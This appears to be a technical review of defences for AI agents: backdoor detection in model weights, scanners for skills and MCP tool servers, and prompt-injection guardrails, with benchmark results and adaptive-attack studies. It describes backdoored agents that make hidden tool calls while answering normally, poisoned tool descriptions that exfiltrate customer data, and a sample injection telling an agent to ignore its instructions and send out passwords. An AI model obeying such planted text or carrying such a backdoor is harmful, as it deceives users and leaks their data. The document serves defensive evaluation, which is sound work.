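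Tests of existing scanners have produced very different false-positive rates. Kellas and colleagues found that ModelScan flagged 6 per cent of harmless models, but Ohayon and colleagues, testing almost the same set, found that it flagged all of them. PickleScan and ModelScan both flagged every harmless file in Ohayon and colleagues' own collection, but neither flagged any in Pradhan and colleagues' test.

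Some of this variation comes from the test designs. Pradhan and colleagues kept only models that Hugging Face's scanners had marked as safe, so related scanners were already likely to report few false positives. Ohayon and colleagues counted any issue that ModelScan reported as a detection, however minor. Software versions and the mix of libraries may explain some of the rest. Even the weights-only unpickler, which either accepts or refuses a file, blocked 38 per cent of harmless models in one test and 2 per cent in another. A published false-positive rate is therefore a poor guide to the rate an organisation will see. Running the tool on models the organisation already uses would take little effort and be more informative.

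### Behaviour stored in the weights

None of these tools examines what a model has learned. A safetensors file can be free of malicious code and still contain a backdoor.

*SilentCall* (2026) describes a backdoor of this kind in an open-weight agent, one whose model weights anyone can download. An ordinary cue in the agent's standing context triggers the backdoor. The agent then makes a different tool call but gives the user the same answer as usual. If the retailer's agent ran on such a model, the employee's report that eight replies had gone out could look normal. Nobody could filter out the cue without knowing what it was.

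One response is to test the model's behaviour. garak, an open-source tool maintained by NVIDIA, sends a model many test prompts, such as attempts at prompt injection or at extracting private data, and checks the replies with automatic detectors. This can show that a model is easy to manipulate, but it will reveal a backdoor only if a prompt contains the trigger. If the trigger is a sequence of three words, each from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are a trillion possible sequences, and a million random attempts would have about a one in a million chance of finding it.

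Other triggers are easier to set off, but only if the tester thinks of them. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes a model that turns harmful when its instructions mention a certain year. It would pass ordinary safety tests run in any other year unless the tester varied the date in the instructions.

Researchers have therefore looked for ways to recover the trigger from a model. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner that relies on two observations. First, backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to plant the backdoor, so a tester can try to get the model to repeat them. Second, a trigger produces unusual patterns in the model's output probabilities and in its attention heads, the parts that relate words in the input to each other. The scanner uses the memorised text and these patterns to reconstruct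 possible triggers. The tester doesn't need to know the trigger or the planted behaviour in advance.

The tests covered models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). On a task where the backdoor made models write insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most of the six models. That analysis concludes that the scanner is useful as one layer of defence but can't certify a large frontier model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) itself describes the research as groundwork for a practical scanner.

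The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) can give the tester clues even when it doesn't find the exact trigger. Other researchers had backdoored a model, using a deployment tag as the trigger. On this model, the method ranked a group of phrases about deployment first, although none of them set off the backdoor. A person could use that clue to investigate further, but an automatic check that relies on seeing bad behaviour would have found nothing.

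Even knowing what a backdoor does may not be enough to find its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues started with the planted behaviour and searched for meaningful triggers, such as a particular year. Their methods worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Looking for signs of tampering in the weights may be easier. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) introduces a way to plant backdoors by editing unused neurons, then tests whether auditors can spot the edits. Language models could identify edited models from the weights alone, with no clean copy for comparison and no hint about the trigger. So could a classifier based on weight patterns that the edit creates. However, the researchers chose those patterns by studying their own attack, so the result doesn't show that the classifier would find backdoors planted in other ways.

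*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), on a US government research programme, shows how to make a test harder. It covers ordinary backdoors, which have one trigger, and composite backdoors, which need two, one in the developer's instructions and one in the user's message. The detector proposes a trigger and a target response, then measures how often inserting that trigger into harmless prompts produces the response. If it finds only half of a composite trigger, it may detect nothing unusual.

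A fourth approach is to monitor the model while it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes an experiment in which simple classifiers, applied to a model's internal activity, detected almost perfectly when a backdoored model was about to misbehave, without needing any information about the trigger. According to the paper, the signal may not carry over to other model families or to a backdoor trained to evade the classifier.

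All the methods that look inside a model need its weights, so a company that rents a model through an online service can't use them. AI News' *Microsoft unveils method detect sleeper agent backdoors* reports that Microsoft's scanner detects backdoors but doesn't remove them, and that the main option after an alert is to discard the model. Specialised retraining has removed backdoors in some experiments, but a buyer would still have to confirm that it had worked.

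An organisation can check an agent's actions without access to the model's weights. *SilentCall* proposes defences that inspect tool calls, because the visible answer shows no sign of the attack. It also cites an experiment by Zhang and Pei in which a backdoored agent leaked user data through disguised retrieval calls, and the guardrail products NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard failed to stop it. By contrast, a fixed rule on where the retailer's agent may send messages applies whether a malicious email or a backdoor prompted the attempt.

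## Controlled tests of scanners for skills and tool servers

### How a scanner judges a skill

A pickle file can run code only through the functions it imports, so a scanner has a definite list of names to check. A skill, however, can do harm through an ordinary sentence that contains no code or suspicious words, and whether that sentence is malicious depends on what the skill is for.

Rules written to detect ordinary malware work poorly on skills. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, ran a large public collection of these rules on 140 skills. Harmless skills set off an average of 106 alerts each, compared with only 60 for malicious ones. Legitimate skills for developers often download software, read passwords and contact outside services, which are actions the rules are designed to flag.

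Scanners made for skills therefore tend to work in several stages. Two skills from the same study show what each stage can contribute. One is harmless and looks up research through an online service. Its set-up instructions download and run the vendor's installer, and its code sends the service an API key (a secret that identifies the customer). The other is malicious and poses as a blockchain monitor. Its instructions tell the agent to send data, labelled as telemetry, to a bare numerical internet address, and to download and run an installer from elsewhere.

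A scanner usually starts by searching the files for known patterns. Both skills download an installer and run it, so a rule for that pattern would match both. Such rules work best when the pattern is the problem. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, scanned the code of public MCP servers and checked 42 alerts of each of seven kinds by hand. Alerts about dependencies without a fixed version were correct 93 per cent of the time. Alerts about command injection, where an outsider's text runs as a command, were correct 17 per cent of the time, because the danger depends on what the program later does with the text.

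Code analysis traces how data moves through a skill's scripts. In the research skill, it would find the API key leaving the computer, which is harmless because the key belongs to the service that receives it. In the blockchain skill, the command that sends the data is in the written instructions, so an analyser that reads only scripts would miss it. After this stage, the harmless research skill may well look worse than the blockchain skill.

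A language model can then read the instructions and code together and judge whether the behaviour fits the skill's purpose. Its answer depends partly on how the scanner frames the task. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) reports that models rely too heavily on a tool's description when asked to confirm that it matches the code, and give too much weight to suspicious details in the code when asked to find a mismatch.

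Finally, the scanner has to combine its findings into one verdict. It may reject a skill after any alert, reject it only after a severe one, or leave the decision to a language model. Truong-Le and colleagues built a hybrid scanner that also runs each skill in a sandbox before deciding. An agent tries out the skill with dummy data, skips dangerous steps and records what it skipped. The blockchain skill got a sandbox score of 100, far above the malware threshold of 35, and the research skill got 27.5, below it. But the language model that made the final decision still classed the research skill as malware. Its report listed the installer both as a normal set-up step and as an attack.

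More context can help settle such cases. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compared skills that scanners had flagged with the GitHub projects around them. Of 2,887 pairings of a flagged skill and a project, only 15 still looked suspicious. This doesn't prove that the rest were harmless, because an attacker can write a whole project to match a malicious skill. Holzbauer and colleagues treat their score as a way to prioritise alerts rather than a verdict.

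### A test on 140 skills

Truong-Le and colleagues collected 700 skills from three public sources. They used 560 to choose settings, such as how many alerts should count as a malicious verdict, and kept 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills for the final test. They ran Cisco's scanner in its default form and with its optional language model.

| Scanner | Malicious skills flagged (of 80) | Harmless skills flagged (of 60) |
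|---|---|---|
| OSS-Detect-Backdoor (Microsoft's rules for ordinary software) | 26 (33%) | 17 (28%) |
| YARA (public malware rules) | 73 (91%) | 49 (82%) |
| Cisco, default | 73 (91%) | 33 (55%) |
| Cisco with a language model | 68 (85%) | 40 (67%) |
| The researchers' hybrid | 68 (85%) | 5 (8%) |

Cisco's scanner did worse on both counts with the language model than without it. This is weak evidence against language models in general, because the test used a small one, with 8 billion parameters. The researchers also judged the two versions differently, counting any alert from the default version as a malicious verdict but using the scanner's own "safe" or "unsafe" label for the other version.

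The hybrid flagged far fewer harmless skills, but it also had much larger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 as the agent in the sandbox. When the researchers kept the hybrid's reasoning models the same and varied the evidence, most of the improvement came from running the skill. With only the skill's content, the system caught 54 malicious skills and wrongly flagged 21 harmless ones. Adding the pattern rules' findings made it flag far fewer skills of both kinds, with 28 caught and 3 wrongly flagged. Adding the sandbox record instead led to 63 caught and 5 wrongly flagged, and adding both led to 68 and 5.

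Running a skill in the sandbox could take up to five minutes, and the reasoning stage typically took about two more. That is fine for a retailer that installs a skill now and then, but a heavy load for a registry that receives thousands. As with model files, a sandbox can miss malware that delays its actions. The researchers ran each skill only once and did not test adaptive attacks. They also took many of the harmless skills from a curated list without checking them, so a few of the alarms counted as false may have been correct.

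In this test, 93 per cent of the hybrid's alerts were correct, but 57 per cent of the test skills were malicious. If 1 per cent of skills are malicious, the precision formula gives:

precision = (0.01 × 0.85) / (0.01 × 0.85 + 0.99 × 0.083) ≈ 9 per cent

For Cisco's default version, the figure is below 2 per cent. Both figures are rough because the test included only 60 harmless skills. The hybrid's false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 18 per cent, which would put its precision anywhere from about 19 down to 5 per cent.

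### Results on unfamiliar collections

A detector can also do well in a test because the test resembles its training data. In *Malicious SkillBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for this effect using skills from 13 public sources. After removing duplicates, they had 7,505 malicious and 2,235 harmless skills. They then trained simple classifiers that learn which words and word pairs are typical of malicious skills.

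When they split the collection at random, their best word classifier caught 96 per cent of the malicious skills in the test portion and flagged 9 per cent of the harmless ones. They then repeated the exercise with three sources reserved for testing. The classifier still caught 96 per cent of the malicious skills, but flagged 62 per cent of the harmless ones. It passed one harmless skill from a website-building company's toolkit in the first test and flagged the same text in the second.

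Wang and colleagues ran three existing scanners on the same skills from the three left-out sources.

| Detector | Malicious skills flagged (of 839) | Harmless skills flagged (of 545) |
|---|---|---|
| Word classifier | 95.6% | 62.4% |
| SkillFortify, offline | 25.3% | 49.9% |
| Cisco, local configuration | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| SkillSpector, without its language model | 0% | 0.55% |

None of these scanners would be much use to the retailer on its own. SkillFortify flagged harmless skills about twice as often as malicious ones, even though some of the test skills came from a benchmark related to the scanner. SkillSpector raised almost no false alarms but missed every malicious skill.

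However, one of the three left-out sources supplied 728 of the 839 malicious skills and no harmless ones, while another supplied 455 of the 545 harmless skills. The results therefore depend heavily on how these two collections were put together, and Wang and colleagues warn against reading them as a pure measure of performance on new sources. Giving the classifier equal numbers of malicious and harmless skills reduced its false-positive rate to 43 per cent, still far above the 9 per cent in the random split.

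### Why one scanner scored 91 per cent and 2.5 per cent

Cisco's scanner ran without its language model in both cases, so the model does not explain the gap between the results, but several other things differed.

- **Threshold.** Truong-Le and colleagues counted any alert as a malicious verdict. Wang and colleagues counted only alerts that the scanner rated high or critical.
- **Input.** Truong-Le and colleagues tested skills with their scripts and other files. Wang and colleagues gave the scanner only a copy of each skill's main instruction file, so its code analysis had little to work on.
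- **Test skills.** The two tests drew on different collections, with different kinds of attack.
- **Software.** The studies used different versions of the scanner, and Wang and colleagues ran theirs with an older pattern-matching component than it officially required.

Wang and colleagues' other results give some idea of the size of these effects. On their whole collection, the scanner caught 6.4 per cent of malicious skills at a false-positive rate of 0.8 per cent, so the choice of test skills mattered. Lowering the threshold to include medium alerts raised the detection rate to 12.7 per cent, still far below 91 per cent, and the false-positive rate to 2.5 per cent. Wang and colleagues did not report results with every alert counted, and neither team varied only the input, so it is not known how much of the gap each difference explains.

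The two results are also less contradictory than they look. In the first test, the scanner was 1.7 times as likely to flag a malicious skill as a harmless one. In the second, it was 2.3 times as likely, though that ratio is based on only six false alarms. The ratio was about eight on Wang and colleagues' whole collection. In the first and second tests, an alert was not strong evidence that a skill was malicious. Much of the difference between their results comes from how readily the scanner flagged skills, whether malicious or harmless.

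A buyer can learn more from the share of passed skills that are malicious. Suppose again that 1 per cent of all skills are malicious. At the rates in the second test, the share among passed skills would be 0.99 per cent, so the retailer would learn almost nothing from a pass. At the rates in the first test, it would fall to about 0.2 per cent, but the scanner would hold back more than half of all harmless skills. A retailer that installs ten skills a year could review every alert by hand and might prefer the sensitive setting, but a registry that blocks skills automatically probably couldn't use it.

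A vendor that quotes 91 per cent recall should therefore also state the false-positive rate at the same threshold, what the scanner read, and whether the test skills came from sources the scanner's developers had used. As with model scanners, the retailer can measure false alarms on skills it already trusts, but it can't easily measure recall because it probably has few malicious skills to test.

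### Poisoned tool descriptions

MCP servers present a similar problem in their tool lists. When the retailer's agent requests the courier's list of tools, the server returns each tool's name, description and a schema of the parameters it accepts.

In tool poisoning, an attacker puts instructions for the model in a tool's description. For example, the description of a parcel-tracking tool could include an instruction to fetch unrelated customer data and include it in a parameter. The employee sees only a request to track a parcel. The poisoned tool may not need to run, because its description can influence how the model uses other tools. Attackers can also put instructions in a tool's schema or results, but the results don't exist yet when a scanner checks the list of tools.

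Shaikh and Montaruli (2026), in *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, tested 45 attack scenarios on 18 models, using 11 frameworks for building agents and one direct connection to a model. Overall, 22.9 per cent of attacks succeeded. Success was defined broadly and included cases where the agent made the tool call that the attacker wanted. The researchers confirmed that a secret had reached the attacker's server in about one in eight successes. Success rates ranged from 0.4 per cent for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7 per cent for Amazon Nova Pro. None of the frameworks deliberately checked for poisoned tool descriptions, and attacks succeeded at similar rates in most of them, so an organisation can't rely on its framework for this protection.

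Shaikh and Montaruli also wrote a scanner that uses pattern rules to check tools before an agent can use them. It rejected 20 of the 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions (7.2 per cent). Some of the scenarios deliver their instructions through tool results or other channels that this check can't cover.

### Tests of existing MCP scanners

Commercial and open-source scanners combine similar methods. According to *MCP-DPT* (2026), a survey of MCP defences, Cisco's MCP Scanner uses pattern rules, a language model and the company's own detection service. MCP-Scan, from the security firm Invariant Labs, inspects tool descriptions and the settings of the user's software.

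*On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Cisco's scanner with its pattern rules only. The researchers made malicious changes to 31 real MCP servers and recorded what happened when an agent used them. The scanner flagged 15.9 per cent of 731 sessions in which an attack took effect, and 16.3 per cent of 1,140 other sessions.

Recall was low for two main reasons. First, some poisoned descriptions were worded differently from the published attacks the rules relied on. For example, a rule might match a set phrase saying that a tool won't work without some other step, but miss a paraphrase. Second, 52 of the 82 malicious server versions changed only the server's code and left the tool list as it was, so no scanner that reads only the list can detect them.

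The false-positive rate is harder to interpret because the 1,140 other sessions include some in which the agent loaded a tampered server but the attack never took effect. A correct alert about a poisoned description could therefore count as a false alarm. King and colleagues' own detectors, most of which use records of what the programs did on the computer, caught 73 to 98 per cent of the attacks at false-positive rates of 3 to 7 per cent. But the researchers had trained most of these detectors on sessions from the same collection, and the detectors judge a session only after it has ended.

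*VIPER-MCP* (2026) reports another poor result for Cisco's scanner, this time when it used a language model. The scanner flagged 35 of 130 servers with known coding flaws and 32 of 130 without them. These were flaws an outsider could exploit, not poisoned descriptions, so the test is little evidence of how well the scanner detects poisoning. The language model tended to flag tools that were powerful for legitimate reasons because it read only the tool descriptions, not the code.

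The scanner in *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) did better on poisoning, detecting 367 of 491 samples (75 per cent). In a separate test on nine vulnerable servers, its static analysis caught both written in Python but none of the seven written in JavaScript, which it couldn't properly parse. Running the servers in a sandbox caught all nine. If the retailer's scanner doesn't support the language of the courier's server, it could return a clean result without having examined the code.

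A learned classifier may cope better with new wording than fixed rules do. *Machine Learning-Based Detection of MCP Attacks* (2026) reports that classifiers performed well on malicious tool descriptions. No single feature marked a description as harmful, so the classifiers had to rely on overall context. The researchers' tool had some success on skills but needed training data from skills. Wang and colleagues' results suggest that such a classifier could raise many false alarms on tool descriptions from unfamiliar sources.

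### Tools that change after the scan

To detect a rug pull, a scanner has to compare the tool list at two points in time. The scanner in *Exposed by Design* (2026) requests the list, waits 30 seconds or calls a tool, and requests the list again. It raises an alert if a tool's name or schema has changed without the notice the protocol provides for. This catches a server that changes its tools during a session, but not one that changes them a week later.

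Shaikh and Montaruli recommend storing a hash of each description so that the user's software can detect later changes. The retailer has to store these hashes itself. Kraishan found that the public MCP registry stores no tool definitions in any of its 72,606 version records, so nobody can look up a tool's earlier description. The protocol also does not notify existing users when a server's registry entry starts pointing to a different host. Of 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 4.2 per cent had changed host in this way.

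But most changes are probably innocent. About half of those 8,900 servers had changed their advertised description, software packages or address between versions. If tool descriptions change at a similar rate, hash alerts will be common and somebody will have to read or scan the new text each time, which is manageable for a retailer with three tools.

A hash of the descriptions would also miss the 52 server versions in King and colleagues' test in which only the code changed. If the retailer runs the courier's server on its own computers, it can pin the version and record a hash of the whole package. If the courier hosts the server, the retailer can't see the code, so it can only check what the server returns and limit what the agent sends.

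## Controlled tests of guardrails that read text

Text guardrails can automatically check what the courier's server returns, along with the other text an agent reads or writes. In the support agent's task, one could check:

- the employee's request, before it reaches the model
- the emails and tool results that the harness adds to the context
- the model's output, such as a reply to a customer
- each tool call the model proposes, before the harness runs it

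*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes several earlier open designs. One is NeMo Guardrails, a 2023 toolkit that lets developers write their own rules to intercept or change unsafe inputs and outputs, so its protection depends on those rules. LlamaFirewall itself, which Meta uses in production, comes with ready-made detectors. Two look for signs of prompt injection, and a third looks for security flaws in code the agent writes.

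### A small classifier, step by step

LlamaFirewall's smaller injection detector, PromptGuard 2, is a classifier that comes in versions with 86 million and 22 million parameters. It would handle a customer's email roughly like this:

1. The harness sends the email's text to the classifier before the agent's model sees it.
2. The classifier returns a score between 0 and 1, which is higher the more the text resembles the attacks it was trained to recognise.
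3. The harness compares the score with a threshold, say 0.5.
4. If the score is above the threshold, the harness drops the email or holds it for a person. Otherwise the email enters the agent's context.

Chennabasappa and colleagues measured recall at the threshold where each classifier flagged 1 per cent of harmless prompts. The larger version caught 97.5 per cent of English-language attacks, the smaller one 88.7 per cent and the first PromptGuard 21.2 per cent. The benchmark is private, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

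The first PromptGuard was meant to detect any attempt to redirect an agent. It raised too many false alarms because it had no information about what the user had asked for. PromptGuard 2 looks only for explicit techniques, such as telling a model to ignore its instructions, so it can miss an attack worded like an ordinary request. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested this with a harmless-sounding instruction planted in a document. The two versions of PromptGuard 2 scored it 0.005 and 0.003, and a detector from Protect AI scored it 0.070. All three would have let it through at a threshold of 0.5.

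### A larger model that compares actions with the request

LlamaFirewall's other injection detector, AlignmentCheck, uses a large language model to judge whether the agent is still doing what the user wanted. After each step, the model receives the user's request, a record of the agent's earlier steps, and the latest action with the agent's reasoning. It writes a short analysis and then a verdict. Its instructions are to give the agent the benefit of the doubt.

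In one test, a user asked an agent to visit two people's websites and send them feedback. The agent fetched the first site, and AlignmentCheck approved this after 0.86 seconds. The agent, which was under attack, then fetched a site the user had never mentioned, and AlignmentCheck flagged this after 1.49 seconds.

This method doesn't rely on suspicious wording. If the retailer's agent started collecting unrelated customers' records while answering emails about late deliveries, the mismatch would be visible even if the attacker had asked politely. A false delivery address would be harder to catch because updating an address can be a normal part of the job.

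An attacker might also try to inject instructions into the checking model. To make this harder, AlignmentCheck reads the agent's reasoning and actions but not the tool results, where an attacker's text usually arrives. Chennabasappa and colleagues acknowledge that some risk remains, because the agent's reasoning may repeat that text.

With Llama 4 Maverick as the checking model, AlignmentCheck caught 83 per cent of the attacks in Meta's own benchmark and wrongly flagged 2.5 per cent of harmless cases. Much smaller models raised far more false alarms.

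### AgentDojo, and what LlamaFirewall achieved on it

AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024, has become a common test bed for such guardrails. It gives an agent 97 tasks in simulated settings, including an office workspace, a Slack workspace, travel booking and banking. To test an attack, the software pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal and plants an instruction in something the agent will read. It separately scores whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's goal. Both scores are necessary because an agent that refused to do anything would resist every attack.

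AgentDojo comes with ready-made attacks. Chennabasappa and colleagues used one of them, a fixed template that presents the attacker's request as important instructions.

| Guardrail | Attack success rate | User tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 (86 million parameters) | 7.5% | 47.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | 43.1% |
| Both | 1.8% | 42.7% |

The two detectors work better together than either does alone, although they miss some of the same attacks. If their misses were independent, about 1.2 per cent of attacks would have succeeded with both in place.

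These results come from recorded runs of ten models. The researchers counted an attack as stopped if a detector would have flagged the run. Attackers couldn't try again after being blocked because the runs were recorded, so the test measures protection against one familiar attack. Chennabasappa and colleagues themselves warn that PromptGuard may not be enough against a wider range of attacks.

### A recent open design

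Ant Group's *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) describes four open models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters, released in July. In fast mode, a model reads the text once and five small classifiers each score a different risk: prompt injection, malicious code, theft of sensitive information, dangerous use of tools, and waste of computing resources. The guardrail flags the text if any score exceeds 50 per cent.

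One example message told an agent to ignore its instructions, read stored passwords and send them to an outside address. It scored 99.8 per cent for injection, 97.5 per cent for theft and 98.9 per cent for dangerous use of tools, but under 0.1 per cent for the other two risks. The fast mode takes 45 to 57 milliseconds per text. A slower mode, meant for later review, takes 3.6 to 7.2 seconds and produces a written explanation of its verdict.

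The developers report F1 scores, which combine precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

All four models scored at least 94 per cent on two test sets that the developers generated in much the same way as the training data, but with different prompts and with near-duplicates removed. On a third set, adapted from five public benchmarks, the models scored 88 to 91 per cent. Help Net Security's *SingGuard-NSFA* reports scores above 94 per cent for all three sets, which doesn't match the developers' results.

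The false-alarm rate also differs greatly between the two test sets, which the F1 scores don't show. The published figures for the largest model in fast mode imply that it wrongly flagged about 5 per cent of harmless requests in the developers' set and about 37 per cent in the public one. Two-thirds of the items in the public set are malicious, so a guardrail that flagged everything would have an F1 score of about 81 per cent. If 1 per cent of incoming texts were malicious, about 16 per cent of alerts would be correct at the 5 per cent false-alarm rate, and about 3 per cent at the 37 per cent rate.

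For benchmarks with injected instructions, the developers cut the malicious text out of the surrounding material and tested SingGuard on that text alone. The results therefore don't show how well it would find one malicious sentence in a long email.

### False alarms on ordinary business text

*Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) tested detectors on the harmless text that agents read. Protect AI's detector flagged 0.5 per cent of web pages and 1.2 per cent of emails, but 30.1 per cent of AgentDojo's tool results. An agent reads several results per task, so blocking on every alert would have stopped 69.1 per cent of the tasks. PIGuard, another open detector, flagged 29.5 per cent of the results and would have stopped 59.8 per cent of the tasks.

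The flagged results contained no instructions. A typical one confirmed a password change. On τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents whose tools return structured data, Protect AI's detector flagged 66.9 per cent of harmless results. If the retailer tried this detector only on its emails, at eight a day, it might expect a false alarm on about one morning in eleven. The agent's order lookups, which also return structured data, could cause many more false alarms.

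Some detectors avoid this problem. The two versions of PromptGuard 2 flagged 0.6 and 0.0 per cent of AgentDojo's harmless tool results, although its narrow scope also makes it miss politely worded attacks. A detector's false-positive rate on ordinary text didn't predict its rate on tool results, but detectors that did badly on one agent benchmark tended to do badly on the other. As with scanners, buyers should therefore test detectors on their own material, in this case the results their tools return.

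Other work from 2026 suggests that false alarms depend on the detector and the text, and aren't an inevitable cost of filtering:

- **Short prompts.** In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), classifiers with at least 4 billion parameters flagged none of 125 harmless prompts, 50 of which contained security terms. With a sample this small, the true rate could be as high as 2.9 per cent. The prompts were also no longer than 45 words, so the result may not apply to long emails.
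- **Web pages.** *BrowseSafe++* (2026) found that a specialised detector with 0.8 billion parameters had a higher F1 score than every general model it was compared with, and wrongly flagged between 1.4 and 7.4 per cent of pages. Detection also depended on the page format. Recall fell by about 14 to 16 percentage points when the same pages were in Markdown, a simple text format, even though the conversion preserved the whole attack.
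- **Business documents.** The developers of a detection toolkit report in *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) that one of their detectors scored perfectly on a synthetic benchmark but caught none of 30 attacks in a fresh set of 50 documents. Their combined system did much better, with rates that correspond to catching 22 of the 30 attacks and flagging 2 of the 20 harmless documents.

Developers often add harmless examples that look suspicious to a detector's training data, so that it learns to accept them. *PIDS-Bench* (2026) found that this reduced false alarms on similar text but did not remove most false alarms on text from outside sources.

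A company could instead ask a general language model to judge each text, but the result depends heavily on the wording of the question. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), one model caught from 11 to 93 per cent of indirect injections, depending on the wording. Its false-positive rate was 1.4 per cent with the wording that caught the fewest and 18.9 per cent with the wording that caught the most. In the same study, PromptGuard 2 detected 48.5 per cent of jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules), about half the rate in Meta's own test.

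Buyers of commercial services have fewer public results to consult. *BELLS-O* (2026) compares Lakera Guard, Azure AI Content Safety and OpenAI's moderation service with open classifiers and general models.

### Delay and cost

Small classifiers add little delay. PromptGuard 2 takes 19 or 92 milliseconds for a text of 512 tokens, depending on the version. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports a median of 14.3 milliseconds for its compact guardrail, but notes that the figure depends on how a company runs the model. Sending the text to a hosted service over the internet adds another 100 to 300 milliseconds, according to *Reflex-Guard* (2026).

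AlignmentCheck is much slower because a large model writes an answer after every action. Suppose the retailer's agent makes 17 tool calls to answer eight emails: one to fetch them, eight to look up orders and eight to send replies. If each check takes about 1.2 seconds, the average in the Slack example, the task takes about 20 seconds longer. Checking 17 short texts with the larger PromptGuard 2 would take under 2 seconds. The retailer would also pay for 17 extra calls to a large model, unless it checked only risky actions such as sending replies, an approach Chennabasappa and colleagues are exploring.

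### What happens when attackers adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against attackers who could adjust to them. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Four defences were text filters: Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's commercial service Model Armor. The other eight changed the prompt, trained the model to resist attacks or used hidden checks.

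The researchers used four general methods: mathematical optimisation, reinforcement learning, automated search by a language model, and a competition with more than 500 human participants. In each case, the attacker tried something, observed the result and revised the attempt. These adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12 defences, although most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero.

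The team tested the text filters with automated search and human attackers on 80 AgentDojo scenarios. The search was allowed up to 800 attempts per scenario and had access to the filter's score. The table gives the search results for two of the four models tested.

| Agent's model | Filter | User tasks completed | Fixed attack success | Adaptive attack success | Median attempts to first success |
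|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| GPT-5 Mini | None | 72% | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| GPT-5 Mini | Protect AI | 42% | 0% | 81% | 81 |
| GPT-5 Mini | PIGuard | 54% | 0% | 49% | 82 |
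| GPT-5 Mini | PromptGuard | 77% | 0% | 75% | 45 |
| GPT-5 Mini | Model Armor | 61% | 0% | 56% | 76 |

The medians leave out scenarios in which the search never succeeded, so they understate the effort needed. The Protect AI rows also leave out some scenarios, because the filter redacted the secret the attacker wanted.

In each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69 per cent of them.

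### Why a fixed test predicts so little

With GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never succeeded, with or without a filter. Adaptive attacks on the same set-ups succeeded 49 to 81 per cent of the time. Set-ups that all scored zero on the fixed test therefore differed widely in how well they resisted adaptive attacks.

A fixed test measures the share of a list of attacks that a filter catches, but real attackers choose what to send. A filter that catches 97.5 per cent of the list still misses one attack in 40, and an attacker needs to find only one text that gets through.

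The fixed attacks may also resemble the filter's training data. Nasr and colleagues note that developers often train defences on known attacks and then rely on the defences to recognise new ones.

Many of the successful attacks in their study didn't look harmful, so a filter that flagged them would also have to flag many ordinary messages. This is a particular problem for the retailer, whose customers legitimately ask it to change an address or cancel an order. Adding more filters of the same kind doesn't solve the problem either, since the team's attacks still worked when several guardrails ran together.

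Training a filter against an attacker who keeps adapting to it may improve it. Nasr and colleagues say that in image recognition, only this kind of training has produced meaningful resistance, and only to the kinds of attack used in training. *WARD* (2026) applies the idea to agents that browse the web. Its developers repeatedly search for attacks that get past the filter and then retrain it on them. They report that no attack succeeded on one benchmark, but this is their own test, and outside attackers may try methods that the training didn't include.

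### Do filters still stop common attacks and raise costs?

Defenders can reply that a filter is useful even if a determined attacker can beat it. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, saying detectors are easy to deploy and can block some unsophisticated attacks.

Their own results give mixed support for this. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard reduced the success of the fixed attack from 30 per cent to zero, and Protect AI's detector halved it. But both filters also cut the share of completed user tasks from 74 to 39 per cent. PromptGuard and Model Armor barely reduced the fixed attack's success, whereas Chennabasappa and colleagues found that PromptGuard 2 reduced the success of the same attack template by 57 per cent. They used recorded runs, different models and possibly a different alert threshold, any of which could explain the gap.

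A filter also adds less when the agent's model already resists common attacks, as GPT-5 Mini did. Even so, a separate check could have caught many of the attacks that agents followed in BrowseSafe++. In 74 per cent of the cases where a model followed an injected instruction, the same model recognised the attack when asked only to look for one.

The evidence that filters slow attackers down is weaker. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, filters raised the median number of attempts from 13 to between 21 and 46. Switching to GPT-5 Mini without a filter raised it to 58. Adding a filter to GPT-5 Mini changed the median to between 45 and 82, so PromptGuard showed no sign of slowing the search. PIGuard was the most resistant filter, with adaptive attacks failing in 29 per cent of scenarios with Gemini and 51 per cent with GPT-5 Mini.

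In the human competition, a higher share of submissions succeeded with PromptGuard than without it on five of six models. The filter probably didn't help the attackers. Participants varied widely in skill and effort, so these rates are a poor measure of how much protection a filter adds.

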